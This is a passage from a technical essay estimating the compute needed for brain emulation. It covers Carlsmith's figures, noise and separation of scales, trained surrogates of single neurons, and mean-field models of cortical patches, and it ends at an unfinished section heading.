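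Much of the gap in these figures comes from choices that remain physical, so the figures don't measure what a trained network could save. In his mechanistic method, Carlsmith already assumes that a synapse takes no compute between spikes, and he assumes simple neurons for most of the range. Making the same two changes to the five-compartment simulation, without plasticity, narrows the gap to about 20-fold. Most of the remaining gap is in the compute per spike. If each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike per second, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s allows about six operations per spike, while an event-driven Tsodyks-Markram synapse needs about a hundred. So the mechanistic estimate is mainly an argument that simple physical models are good enough. The image-recognition estimate is better evidence for non-physical replacements, because the variables in that network don't stand for anything in the visual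 cortex, but it depends on the made-up numbers.

The gap would be much wider if a faithful emulation needed more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10²² FLOP/s for a full electrophysiological simulation, which is ten million times more than 10¹⁵. But if experiments showed that a neuron's output depends on thousands of compartments, they would also make it less plausible that a few operations per spike can match the brain's abilities. A ten-million-fold saving requires an intricate mechanism that computes something simple.

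Carlsmith also discusses a result that points the other way. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to predict the output of one detailed cortical neuron, and running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 140 times as much as the five-compartment simulation of the whole brain. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence that brains need this much compute, since a smaller network might predict the neuron equally well. But the result shows that dropping the physics doesn't guarantee that a replacement needs little compute.

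### The same tasks or the same brain

The 10¹⁵ figure is for what Carlsmith calls a generic human brain. A system would meet his standard if it could solve a hard software problem or review a scientific paper as well as a person. He explicitly doesn't require continuity with a particular person's identity, so the system needn't have anyone's memories. He also separates his question from two harder ones: how much compute a system needs if it must work in a brain-like way, and how much it needs if a realistic training process must be able to produce it. A copy of a particular brain has to meet some version of the first constraint, and an engineer who wants to build one that runs on less compute also faces the second.

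Carlsmith counts only operations and assumes that storage and communication are sufficient. About 15 H100s could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but storing the synapses of a particular brain at 16 bytes each, or 2.7 petabytes in total, takes about 34,000. A generic system may be able to store the skills it needs far more compactly, but a copy has to keep whatever makes that person's knowledge and habits different from everyone else's. Nobody knows how much of the 2.7 petabytes that requires. If a copy needed all of it, a 14,000-fold cut in arithmetic would shrink the machine only about sixfold, from 209,000 chips to about 34,000, leaving memory traffic aside.

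An estimate that a certain amount of compute is enough also gives no method for finding the program. Carlsmith compares his work to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which can show that 100,000 bricks are enough for a crossing but not how to build a bridge with fewer. Compute has not been the obstacle to simulating the nematode worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

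More data alone may not solve this. In an experiment that Carlsmith describes, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in the chip, but the methods found structure in its activity without revealing how it processes information. Training a network could in principle avoid this problem, because an engineer can fit a function to examples without understanding it. The engineer still has to know which inputs and outputs to record, and over how long a period.

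### Separation of scales

A gas is the standard case of a system that is simple at a large scale and hopelessly complicated at a small one. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. To follow them individually, a program would need at least six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity, or 1.5 × 10²³ in all. To find the pressure P, it needs only three:

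P = N · k · T / V

N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k Boltzmann's constant. The formula is very nearly exact for real air. Random variation barely affects it, because the variation in a sum of N independent contributions shrinks relative to the total as 1/√N, which here is about six parts in a trillion.

The gas law works because molecules are interchangeable, collisions quickly erase the effects of where each one started, and pressure is the combined effect of an enormous number of molecules. Brains differ on all three counts. Synapses aren't interchangeable, since swapping the strengths of many of them would scramble what a network has learned. They also keep traces of past activity for years, and an emulation that averaged those traces away would lose the person's memories. Finally, each neuron combines far fewer events. A neuron with 2,000 synapses, each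 receiving one spike per second, gets about 40 spikes in 20 milliseconds. If they arrive independently, that total varies by about 16%, so the neuron doesn't respond to a smooth average as a pressure gauge does.

Small events in the brain can also be amplified enough to affect behavior. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments by Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

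A computer is a more promising comparison. Every bit matters, so nothing averages out, but an emulator can still ignore the exact voltages because each logic gate restores its output to a clean high or low level. An error of a few hundredths of a volt disappears at the next gate. Neurons do something similar when they spike, since one pushed just past its threshold sends much the same pulse as one pushed far past it. This is the physical basis for Carlsmith's claim that only the signals between cells matter.

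The restoration is incomplete, though. A spike can come slightly early or late, which matters in some circuits, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds from spike times accurate to less than a millisecond. Carlsmith also cites evidence that the state of the axon, and not just whether it fires, can affect what happens at the synapse. Slow processes inside the cell also matter, because a change that doesn't affect spikes today may alter them next week. Fast and slow processes interact in real neural systems, and Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies small circuits in crustaceans, told Carlsmith that the customary division between them partly reflects what researchers can measure and compute.

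Marder studies a circuit of about 30 neurons in a crab's stomach that produces a rhythm to control the stomach's muscles. Carlsmith suggests that a program might generate the rhythm directly, with no neuron models, which would be a clear example of a non-physical simplification. But according to Marder, the biophysical details help the circuit switch smoothly between modes of operation, and most computational models can't reproduce those transitions. A rhythm generator fitted to steady activity would therefore stop matching the circuit when the animal needed to change pace.

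In other cases, neurons may compute nothing beyond the simple function. When an object rushes towards a locust, one neuron helps trigger its escape. Researchers think that currents in this neuron's dendrites and cell body carry out logarithms, additions and multiplications. If they are right, a program could do the same arithmetic in a few operations. Both examples come from small circuits whose function researchers could identify, but for most of the brain they don't know what the circuits compute.

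Sandberg and Bostrom point out that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if no level of the brain could be separated from the ones below it. Anyone who expects a detailed emulation to work therefore already assumes one separation of scales. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations also assume one, since they track the share of channels that are open instead of each channel. The disagreement is about whether another separation exists higher up, at the level of whole neurons or groups of them. A computer-like separation at the level of the neuron would reduce the operations per neuron but leave every connection in place. Reducing the number of connections as well would require groups whose neurons are interchangeable, as molecules are.

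### The argument from noise

A neuron given the same input twice doesn't produce exactly the same spikes. One reason is that a spike arriving at a synapse releases transmitter only some of the time, with a probability that ranges from below 10% to above 90% across release sites. A biological system's noise floor is how much it varies between repeated runs under the same conditions. Richard Naud and colleagues compared a two-compartment model with a pyramidal cell in a dish and found that 50% of the spikes coincided. The score rose to 72% once they corrected for the variation in the cell's own responses.

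Since the brain works despite this variation, a model should be able to leave out anything with a smaller effect. Estimates of the precision of the brain's own variables support this. Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. Christof Koch put the resolution of a membrane voltage at 6 to 7 bits, or roughly a hundred levels, compared with billions for a 32-bit number. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for transmission at a synapse, although learning may need more precision.

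Noise also bears on how exactly a model must reproduce individual spikes. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulated network, and within half a second the whole firing pattern was different. Real brains undergo such disturbances constantly and keep working. Carlsmith takes this as a reason to doubt that most of the brain depends on exact spike times, and guesses that firing rates are enough in many circuits, though not all. The result could also mean that the simulated network lacked something that stabilises real ones.

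Being smaller than the noise is not enough to make an error harmless, because random errors cancel and systematic ones don't. Suppose that each synapse delivers one unit of current per spike on average, with a random variation of 0.5. A simplified model omits some mechanism and delivers 0.98 units. At a single synapse, the error is 25 times smaller than the noise. When the currents of many independent synapses add up, the noise grows with the square root of their number, while the error grows in proportion to it:

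| Synapses added together | Expected current | Random variation | Missing current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 625 | 625 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 200 |

At 10,000 synapses, the missing current is four times the random variation. Systematic error also outgrows random variation over time. For example, a synapse might change once per second, with random changes of 0.1% of its original strength and a systematic error of 0.001%. After a day, or 86,400 changes, the random part would typically reach 29% and the systematic part 86%, unless some other process pulled the strength back.

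A modeller can correct for an omitted mechanism by increasing every simulated current by 2%, but only if the mechanism always has the same effect. If a neuromodulator lowers the current to 96% of its normal value half of the time, a model fixed at 98% is right on average but wrong in both conditions, and all the synapses the neuromodulator affects are wrong in the same direction at once. Such an error might not make an emulation less capable, since people presumably differ by more than this in how their synapses respond, and they can all think. But it could change, for example, how an emulation of a particular person reacts under stress or what it learns.

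The noise floor may be lower than it looks. Romain Brette argues that much of the variation between trials may come from changes in the neuron's state that the experimenter didn't control. Suppose a cell's spike count varies by 10 from trial to trial, with 8 due to shifts in attention and 6 to true noise (the squares add, so 64 + 36 = 100). A model that ignores attention would be off by 10, which equals the apparent noise floor, so it would pass a test against that floor even though a model that included attention could get its error down to 6.

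Some of the noise may also be useful, so a modeller can't always remove it. A neuron whose average input settles just below its threshold never fires in a noiseless model, but a real one fires occasionally, when noise pushes it over the threshold. Putting the noise back should take little compute, because the number of transmitter packets released follows a fairly simple distribution. One of Carlsmith's experts, Erik De Schutter, considers it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

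The largest savings from noise would come from redundancy. If a thousand neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, their average fluctuates only about 3% as much as a single neuron does, and one variable could represent them all. Carlsmith lists such redundancy among the reasons why even 10¹³ FLOP/s might be more than the brain's tasks need. But much of what neuroscientists know about neurons during behaviour comes from animals doing very simple tasks. Neurons that look redundant when a rat chooses to turn left or right might carry different information when it does something harder.

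## Replacing a neuron with a learned function

A single neuron is probably the easiest part of the brain to replace with a trained network, because modellers already have detailed equations for many cell types and can generate as many examples of a cell's behaviour as they need. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes an early version from 2003, in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel predicted the output of a pyramidal neuron with a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies from that period predicted only a cell's average firing rate, but a surrogate that replaces a cell in an emulation has to reproduce its individual spikes.

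### Training a surrogate on a detailed neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron from the deep part of a rat's cortex. The model has 639 compartments, with a dozen types of ion channel in its dendrites. They proceeded as follows:

1. They simulated the cell under many different inputs. Each compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, 1,278 in all. Spikes arrived at random, at rates that changed within each six-second run, so the data included both quiet and busy stretches. The cell itself fired about once per second.
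2. They cut the simulations into steps of one millisecond. Each example paired the spikes that had recently arrived at every synapse with the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.
3. They trained a network to predict the voltage and the spikes from the inputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs, to reduce the prediction error.
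4. They tested the network on simulations that they had not used in training.

Only the first step requires knowledge of how the cell works, but all the later steps depend on it. If the detailed model is inaccurate, even a surrogate that matches it perfectly will have the same errors.

Ordinary networks failed on this cell, even when they were deep and wide. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a sliding window of recent input at every millisecond, worked but needed seven layers of 128 units each. The version published in the journal Neuron, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

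On unseen inputs, the network's voltage predictions had a root mean square error of 0.71 millivolts and explained 94.6% of the variance. For spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues report an AUC of 0.9911, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. The cell fires once per second, so on average about nine of the 999 silent milliseconds in each second score higher than a millisecond with a real spike. To turn scores into spikes, the researchers chose a cutoff that misclassifies 0.2% of the silent milliseconds as spikes, or about two false alarms per second. Some of these may be harmless, because a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Still, the AUC alone isn't enough to judge whether the surrogate could replace the cell in a network.

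The network needed most of its depth because of NMDA receptors. Their current depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one such synapse depends on its neighbours. The current also fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the AMPA receptors that carry fast excitation. A network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913 when the excitatory synapses had only AMPA receptors, while one of the same width reached only 0.9769 when the cell had NMDA receptors.

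A network with fewer layers can still have many weights, so removing a cell's NMDA receptors may not greatly reduce the compute needed to imitate it. The single-layer network that failed on the full cell covered 43 milliseconds of input, so its hidden layer had 1,278 × 128 × 43, or about 7 million, weights. If the network that succeeded on the cell without NMDA receptors covered a similar window, it needed most of the compute of the seven-layer one.

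In an emulation, a surrogate would also receive inputs that nobody anticipated in training. According to the 2021 paper, the network for the full cell generalised well to inputs far outside the training data. The preprint gives a small example using a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. The researchers trained a network with four hidden units on random spikes, then activated the synapses one after another, five milliseconds apart, in various orders. The network's predictions of the peak voltage correlated with the simulated peaks at 0.99, compared with 0.86 for an index that earlier researchers had devised for this purpose. This is encouraging, but nine synapses can fire in only 362,880 orders, a tiny number compared with the patterns that a whole cell can receive.

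### A 2,000-fold speed-up with more arithmetic

The best-known speed figure for this surrogate is a speed-up of about 2,000 times over the compartmental model. It comes from the first version of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a preprint that Beniaguev and colleagues posted in April 2019. A thread on the forum of Numenta, a company that works on brain-inspired AI, quotes the figure from the preprint's discussion section. The 2020 revision says only "several orders of magnitude" and gives no timings or hardware for the comparison.

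The number is plausible. The detailed cell in Neuron_Reduce's main test had about as many compartments and took 58 seconds of computing per simulated second. A surrogate 2,000 times faster would take 0.029 seconds. To judge whether a GPU could run it that fast, we need to know how many operations the surrogate performs.

The preprint doesn't list how many milliseconds each layer covers, but the total number of weights is enough for an estimate. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, put it at around 10 million. At each millisecond the network uses every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition:

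10,000,000 weights × 2 operations × 1,000 steps per second = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

This agrees with the figure Carlsmith uses. Doing that much arithmetic in 0.029 seconds takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per second, which is 1% of what an H100 can do and well below what 2019 GPUs could do.

But the surrogate's 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is also 5,800 times the 3.45 million FLOP/s that a five-compartment neuron needs, and probably more than the original cell needs. At the survey's 690 operations per compartment per millisecond, the cell's 639 compartments take 4.4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. That figure covers only the two channel types of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations and leaves out the synapses. Even if the extra channels and the synapses multiplied it by ten, the surrogate would still do over four times as much arithmetic.

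So a surrogate can finish 2,000 times sooner than one simulator and still need far more compute than a modest physical model. The speed comes from how well each calculation fits the hardware. A solver has to take its time steps in order, while a convolutional network tested on a recorded input can calculate every millisecond of the output at once, as one large batch of matrix multiplications. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes a different learned surrogate that gained even more speed this way. With up to 5,000 layer 5 cells running at once, it was over 10,000 times faster than NEURON, the standard simulator, but the surrogate ran on a GPU and NEURON on a single CPU.

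Part of this advantage would disappear in an emulation. A neuron's input in each millisecond depends on what other neurons did in the one before, so a program can't calculate a whole second of activity at once. It can still process many neurons in parallel.

At human scale, better use of the hardware doesn't make up for the extra arithmetic. An H100 reaches roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on its tensor cores. Even at that rate, giving each of 86 billion neurons its own network would take 1.7 million chips. The five-compartment neurons would need about 4,500 chips for their arithmetic, without using the tensor cores.

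Event-driven calculation could reduce the compute needed. Even in the busiest stretches of the training data, only about 16 of the 1,278 inputs carry a spike in any millisecond, so most of the multiplications in the network's first layer are by zero. If that layer covers 50 milliseconds, it contains about 8.2 million of the 10 million weights, and a program could skip nearly all of its multiplications. The other 1.8 million weights would still require 3.6 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, about a thousand times as much as five compartments.

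### A surrogate with its own memory

A convolutional network takes a lot of compute largely because it doesn't store anything between steps. Beniaguev and colleagues also trained a surrogate for an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single unit was enough, but it needed a weight for each synapse at each of the past 80 milliseconds. That makes 8,000 weights, which take 16,000 operations per millisecond. The original neuron keeps the same history in one number, its voltage. It needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, plus at most 200 to add up its inputs, so the surrogate takes about 70 times as much compute as the original.

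The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron that Spieler and colleagues designed avoids this by storing a small set of memory values, each of which leaks away at its own rate. A memory value m changes at each step by the rule

m(t) = κ · m(t−1) + λ · (1 − κ) · Δm(t), where κ = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the time step, τ is the time constant of that memory, and λ is a constant that allows faster updates. A small network with one hidden layer calculates the proposed change Δm from the current synaptic input and all the memory values. The spike probability and the voltage are weighted sums of the memory values. With one memory value and no hidden layer, the model is close to an integrate-and-fire neuron without the reset.

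Spieler and colleagues trained and tested the ELM neuron on the same simulated cell as Beniaguev and colleagues, who had released their data. The ELM neuron passed an AUC of 0.991, which the earlier group had proposed as good enough, with 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier group's network. An LSTM, an older general-purpose network that also has a memory, needed 266,000.

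A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs along each of 45 virtual branches and feeds only those sums to the small network. It passed the same mark with 8,104 parameters, and a smaller version reached 0.9915 with 5,329. That is over a thousand times fewer than in the convolutional network used for the same cell, and the reduction required no better data or hardware. Beniaguev and colleagues had warned that their convolutional network gave only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, and the smaller models showed that this limit was very loose.

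Branch-ELM is a non-physical model, but it works with so few parameters partly because its structure copies the neuron's anatomy. Neighbouring inputs in the data usually sit on the same dendrite, and the model sums them together. When Spieler and colleagues ignored that ordering, the accuracy dropped.

In experiments that removed or shrank parts of the ELM neuron, it needed 10 to 20 memory values to predict accurately. The most useful time constants were around 25 milliseconds, which is typical of a cortical neuron's membrane. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. An integrate-and-fire neuron fitted to the same data had an AUC of only 0.9117, which means that, on average, it ranked about 88 of every 1,000 silent milliseconds above a millisecond with a real spike.

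The table uses the same rule as before, two operations per parameter per millisecond. The last column gives the number of Hodgkin-Huxley compartments that the same compute could simulate.

| Model of one neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s | Equivalent in compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 29,000 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 770 |
| ELM | 53,000 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 150 |
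| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 23 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 15 |
| Five-compartment neuron | – | 3.45 × 10⁶ | 5 |

Branch-ELM can run with less compute than this. About 4,500 of its 8,104 parameters are weights on individual inputs. Every input spike's effect fades with the same 5-millisecond time constant, so a program could keep one running total per branch and update it only when a spike arrives. The remaining 3,600 parameters take 7.2 × 10⁶ FLOP/s, about as much as ten compartments. The smallest version would take about as much as seven.

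Switching to Branch-ELM would therefore reduce compute at least 60-fold for a modeller who needs all 639 compartments, and by more once the extra channels are counted, but it would about double the compute for a modeller who needs only five. Whether five are enough depends on how well they predict the spikes of a real pyramidal cell. Spieler and colleagues compared their model with point neurons but not with neurons of a few compartments, and testing those on the same data would take little compute.

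Some of the saving comes from a longer time step. The surrogate takes one step per millisecond, while the physical models here take ten. A one-millisecond step is fine for many cortical circuits but too coarse for circuits that depend on finer timing.

The neuron model that the surrogate imitates is itself simplified. Its 1,278 inputs represent about 10,000 synapses, or around eight each. All excitatory synapses have the same maximum strength, which never changes, so the surrogate has no plasticity. In a particular person's brain, every synapse would have its own strength, and a surrogate would have to respond correctly to strengths that were not in its training data.

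A surrogate also doesn't shrink the stored state. Its 8,104 parameters take up 32 kilobytes at 4 bytes each. Separate sets for all 86 billion neurons would take up 2.8 petabytes, about the same as the 2.7 petabytes for the synapses in the five-compartment simulation, and the program would still need to store which neurons connect to which. Training would be an even bigger obstacle. Spieler and colleagues trained each model in under 24 hours on one GPU. If every neuron took a full day, a million GPUs would need about 235 years, so neurons would have to share most of their parameters.

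### One network for a whole cell type

*Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (Ghafourpour, Zhao et al., 2026) describes one surrogate for many neurons of the same type. It extends NOBLE, an earlier model that covered a single neuron. Both are neural operators, networks that map one function to another. Here the input is a current over time, and the output is the voltage at the cell body over time. The network also receives a few measured features, such as the depth of the voltage dip after a spike, that specify which neuron to imitate.

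The data come from inhibitory neurons in the human temporal cortex. Each neuron had up to 60 detailed models with different channel settings, chosen because they reproduced features of the recordings. NOBLE could distinguish the models of a single neuron by two features, the current at which the cell starts to fire and how steeply its firing rate rises above that current. Across many neurons, these two features don't reliably distinguish cells, because cells that share them can behave quite differently. The new network uses six features for PVALB cells, a fast-spiking type. Using the original two instead nearly tripled its error on the inverse of the intervals between spikes.

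For PVALB cells, the table shows how far the surrogate is from the simulator it imitates and how far that simulator is from recordings of living neurons.

| Measure | Surrogate against simulator | Simulator against recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 1.73% | 12.97% |
| Number of spikes | 19.27% | 42.50% |
| Inverse of the interval between spikes | 16.97% | 47.13% |
| Height of spikes | 8.73% | 16.38% |
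| Width of spikes | 10.54% | 33.97% |
| Firing missed altogether | 1.87% | 0.59% |

The voltage error looks excellent, but accurate spikes matter more for an emulation. Spikes take up only a small part of each trace, so a surrogate can follow the voltage closely on average and still get them wrong. Ghafourpour and colleagues gave spikes extra weight in training for this reason, yet the error in the number of spikes is still 19%. That would affect a downstream neuron more than a small error in the resting voltage.

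Even so, the simulator is the larger source of error on every measure except missed firing. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the surrogate raises the total voltage error only from 12.97% to 13.1%, and the spike-count error from 42.5% to about 47%. Ghafourpour and colleagues conclude that improving the simulator, or training directly on enough recordings, may matter as much as improving the surrogate. The comparison with living cells is rough, though, because the study had only one or two recordings per cell.

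All the surrogate errors in the table are for neuron models that were in the network's training data, tested at current strengths that were not. This is a fairly easy test, and the researchers also set up a harder one by keeping ten models and two entire PVALB cells out of the training data. Success on cells outside the training data would matter more for an emulation, since most neurons in a brain would be new to the network, but two cells of one type can't represent the variety in a cortex.

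The largest reported speed-up is 3,640-fold. The detailed solver made 10,000 predictions one at a time in about 36,200 seconds, or 3.6 seconds each. The surrogate took about one millisecond per prediction on a GPU that handled them in batches of five. Without batching it was 1,940 times faster, so batching accounts for slightly less than a factor of two. Both figures compare a GPU with a solver that ran one job at a time. If each of the workstation's 12 processor cores had run its own copy of the solver at full speed, the 3,640-fold speed-up would have been closer to 300-fold.

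This surrogate can't yet replace a neuron in a network. It was trained on steady current steps, while a neuron in a brain receives thousands of brief, irregular currents at different places on its dendrites. The surrogate also takes its whole input at once, but in a brain, a neuron's later input may depend on its own earlier spikes. The study does show that one set of weights can cover 16 cells and 810 detailed models, which makes the training problem look much less hopeless than if each neuron needed its own network.

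### Learning only part of the neuron

A modeller can also keep the equations that are well understood and train a network to supply only the missing current. Beck, Deistler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs*, do this with a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network calculates how fast a variable changes and a standard solver then follows it over time. The voltage equation becomes

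C · dV/dt = I(known) + I(learned)

The learned current can replace an ion channel whose behaviour nobody has measured. The network then supplies two functions, which determine how far the channel's gate eventually opens at a given voltage and how quickly it does so. An experimenter could check both in a living cell, so this is still a physical model.

Beck and colleagues tested this on a simulated single-compartment neuron. They removed the potassium channel and trained a replacement on one voltage trace, recorded with a steady current of 15 picoamperes. The hybrid model stayed accurate over a stimulus twice as long as the one in training, and at currents from 9 to 21 picoamperes. The learned functions matched the true ones at voltages the neuron often reached, but were less accurate at extreme voltages, where the training trace contained little data. Training was also unreliable, succeeding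 in 85% of 20 attempts with clean data and only 40% of attempts with the most noise they added.

A surrogate with a memory feeds its own past results into its next prediction, so small errors can build up when it runs for longer than the period it was trained on. A convolutional network avoids this because each prediction depends only on a fixed window of input, but this also means it can't reproduce anything slower than its window. The tests so far are short. Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on half-second samples and ran it for two seconds. Reviewers of *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* asked how its surrogate would perform after 5, 10 or 100 seconds, and whether it would still work with 2,000 or 20,000 synapses instead of 200. The paper includes a continuous run of 25 seconds. A one-day emulation would be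 about 3,500 times longer than that.

Beck and colleagues also used the hybrid method to save compute. They replaced the dendrites of a detailed cortical neuron with a learned current and kept only the cell body as a physical compartment, which reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The result on longer stimuli doesn't carry over to this model, because it comes from the potassium-channel test, which used a neuron without dendrites.

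In the reduced neuron, a few hidden variables summarise the state of the dendrites and change according to their own values and the voltage at the cell body. The equations have no term for a spike that arrives at a synapse on a dendrite. The model can therefore learn how the dendrites affect a cell body that receives a current, but not how they process their own inputs, which is the main reason to simulate them. Adding synaptic inputs to the equations for the hidden variables would fix this and make the dendritic part of the model similar to an ELM neuron, attached to a cell body whose voltage an experimenter could still measure. Neuron_Reduce keeps every input in the calculation and achieved a 42-fold speed-up on its main test cell without any training.

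## Replacing circuits, regions or a whole brain

Surrogates for single neurons leave every connection between neurons in place, and storing those connections already determines how large the machine must be. To shrink it further, a modeller has to replace whole groups of neurons along with the synapses that join them. Mean-field models do this with equations for the average activity of a population. A network trained on recordings from a living brain can instead predict how neurons respond without representing the wiring between them. The most drastic option is distillation, which would train a smaller network to imitate a detailed emulation, perhaps using only the emulation's behaviour. Researchers have built and tested many mean-field models and several networks trained on recordings, but nobody has distilled a brain emulation because no faithful one exists.

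### Three equations for ten thousand neurons

A simulation of a patch of cortex with 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons, each receiving 1,000 synapses from the others, has to keep track of 10 million synapses. If the wiring is random, each neuron gets about 800 inputs from excitatory cells and 200 from inhibitory ones. When excitatory cells fire νe times per second on average and inhibitory cells νi times, each neuron receives roughly 800·νe excitatory and 200·νi inhibitory spikes per second. Since every neuron gets nearly the same mixture, the modeller only needs to work out how one typical cell of each type responds to it.

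Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, review a family of models that work this way:

1. From νe and νi, the modeller calculates the typical cell's mean voltage V, the size σ of its random fluctuations, and the time τV that a fluctuation lasts.
2. These determine how often the cell fires. If the voltages follow a bell curve, the firing rate F is the probability that the voltage is above the threshold, divided by τV.
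3. The population's actual rate moves towards F with a time constant T.

With one more variable for fatigue, the whole patch becomes three equations:

T · dνe/dt = Fe(νe, νi, W) − νe

T · dνi/dt = Fi(νe, νi) − νi

τw · dW/dt = −W + b · τw · νe + a · (V − E)

W is the average adaptation current, which builds up as excitatory cells fire and makes them harder to excite. The constants a and b set its strength, τw sets how slowly it changes, and E is the resting voltage.

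A cell's firing rate depends on the fluctuations in its voltage as much as on the mean. Suppose the threshold is 10 millivolts above the mean voltage and a fluctuation lasts 20 milliseconds. If the standard deviation of the voltage, σ, rises from 4 to 5 millivolts with the same mean, the firing rate rises from 0.3 to 1.1 times per second.

A fixed threshold is too simple. When Yann Zerlaut and colleagues compared the formula with simulated neurons of the integrate-and-fire family, the goodness of fit was about 84.6%. It rose to 99.0% when they let the threshold depend on the mean, size and speed of the fluctuations, which took four fitted numbers. Those numbers don't correspond to anything in the cell. But a mean-field model is still a physical simplification in terms of its variables, because an experimenter can measure average firing rates and voltages.

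### When the averages are accurate

The derivation needs large populations because a small group's firing rate fluctuates too much for one number to describe it. If each of N neurons fires independently at an average rate F, and at most once in a time bin of length T, the variance of the population's rate is F · (1/T − F)/N. For 8,000 neurons at 5 spikes per second and bins of 5 milliseconds, the standard deviation is about 0.35 spikes per second, or 7% of the average rate. For 80 neurons, it is 70%.

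It also needs weak correlations. If every pair of those 8,000 neurons had a correlation of 0.01, the population's rate would vary nine times as much, by about 3 spikes per second. Strong synchrony, as in an epileptic seizure, breaks the assumption completely. The wiring must be close to random too, so that every neuron receives a representative sample of the population's activity. Individual inputs must be weak and numerous, and must change slowly enough for the typical cell to keep up.

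The 2009 equation that predicts how these fluctuations build up within a population left out a term as large as some of those it kept. Bossard and colleagues found the mistake 17 years later, when they derived the equation again. If a rise of 1 spike per second in a population's rate feeds back to push the rate down by 0.9, the corrected equation predicts 20 times as much variance as the old one. They confirmed the correction against exact solutions of the underlying probability model, but nobody has yet compared it with a network of spiking neurons. The mistake doesn't affect the three equations above, because they leave fluctuations out.

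### How well mean-field models perform

The main tests compare a mean-field model with a simulated network of 10,000 spiking neurons, each receiving input from a random 5% of the others, or about 500 neurons. According to Bossard and colleagues, an early version without W matched the spread of spontaneous activity but put the average rates slightly too high and the voltage fluctuations too low. It also missed a resonance at about 50 cycles per second and the period of reduced excitability that followed a strong stimulus in the spiking network. Matteo di Volo and colleagues fixed this last failure by adding W, and their model reproduced a dip that lasts hundreds of milliseconds.

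No single value of the time constant T worked best for all kinds of activity, which is a weakness because a real circuit switches between these kinds by itself. Modellers used 5 milliseconds to capture responses to visual stimuli, 20 milliseconds as a default, and 50 milliseconds to get the right durations when the network alternated between active and silent periods. With T at 50 milliseconds, the assumption of one spike per bin also fails above 20 spikes per second, a rate that inhibitory neurons can reach during active periods.

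Maria Sacha and colleagues modelled the whole cortex as 68 regions, each described by the same three equations and connected using measured long-range wiring. They imitated the anaesthetic propofol by making inhibitory currents last longer and adaptation stronger. In brain scans, activity follows the wiring more closely under propofol and in deep sleep, but not under ketamine. The model showed the same pattern but exaggerated the size of the effect. This is a success for so few equations, but it concerns averages over enormous numbers of cells. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) make a similar point about the spiking simulation of 86 billion neurons, which its builders fitted to functional MRI, a measure of blood oxygen. They write that such comparisons can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

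The savings are very large. Evaluating the three equations once takes about 232 operations, by the review's count. At ten thousand steps per second, the whole patch needs 2.3 million FLOP/s, less than one five-compartment neuron. The table compares this with simulating a patch of 10,000 neurons firing at one spike per second, with 10 million synapses.

| Model of the patch | FLOP/s | Relative to mean-field |
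|---|---|---|
| Five-compartment neurons, every synapse at every step | 8.3 × 10¹¹ | 360,000 |
| Point neurons, synapses only on spikes | 1.0 to 1.4 × 10⁹ | 450 to 600 |
| Mean-field | 2.3 × 10⁶ | 1 |

The mean-field figure doesn't grow with the number of neurons in the patch, but links between patches can add a lot of computation. A human brain would divide into 8.6 million patches of this size, which need only 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in total. Linking every patch to every other would take 74 trillion links, nearly half as many as the brain has synapses. A modeller could omit most of these links, since no patch connects to the whole brain, but would have to know which ones to omit.

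### When individual synapses carry the memory

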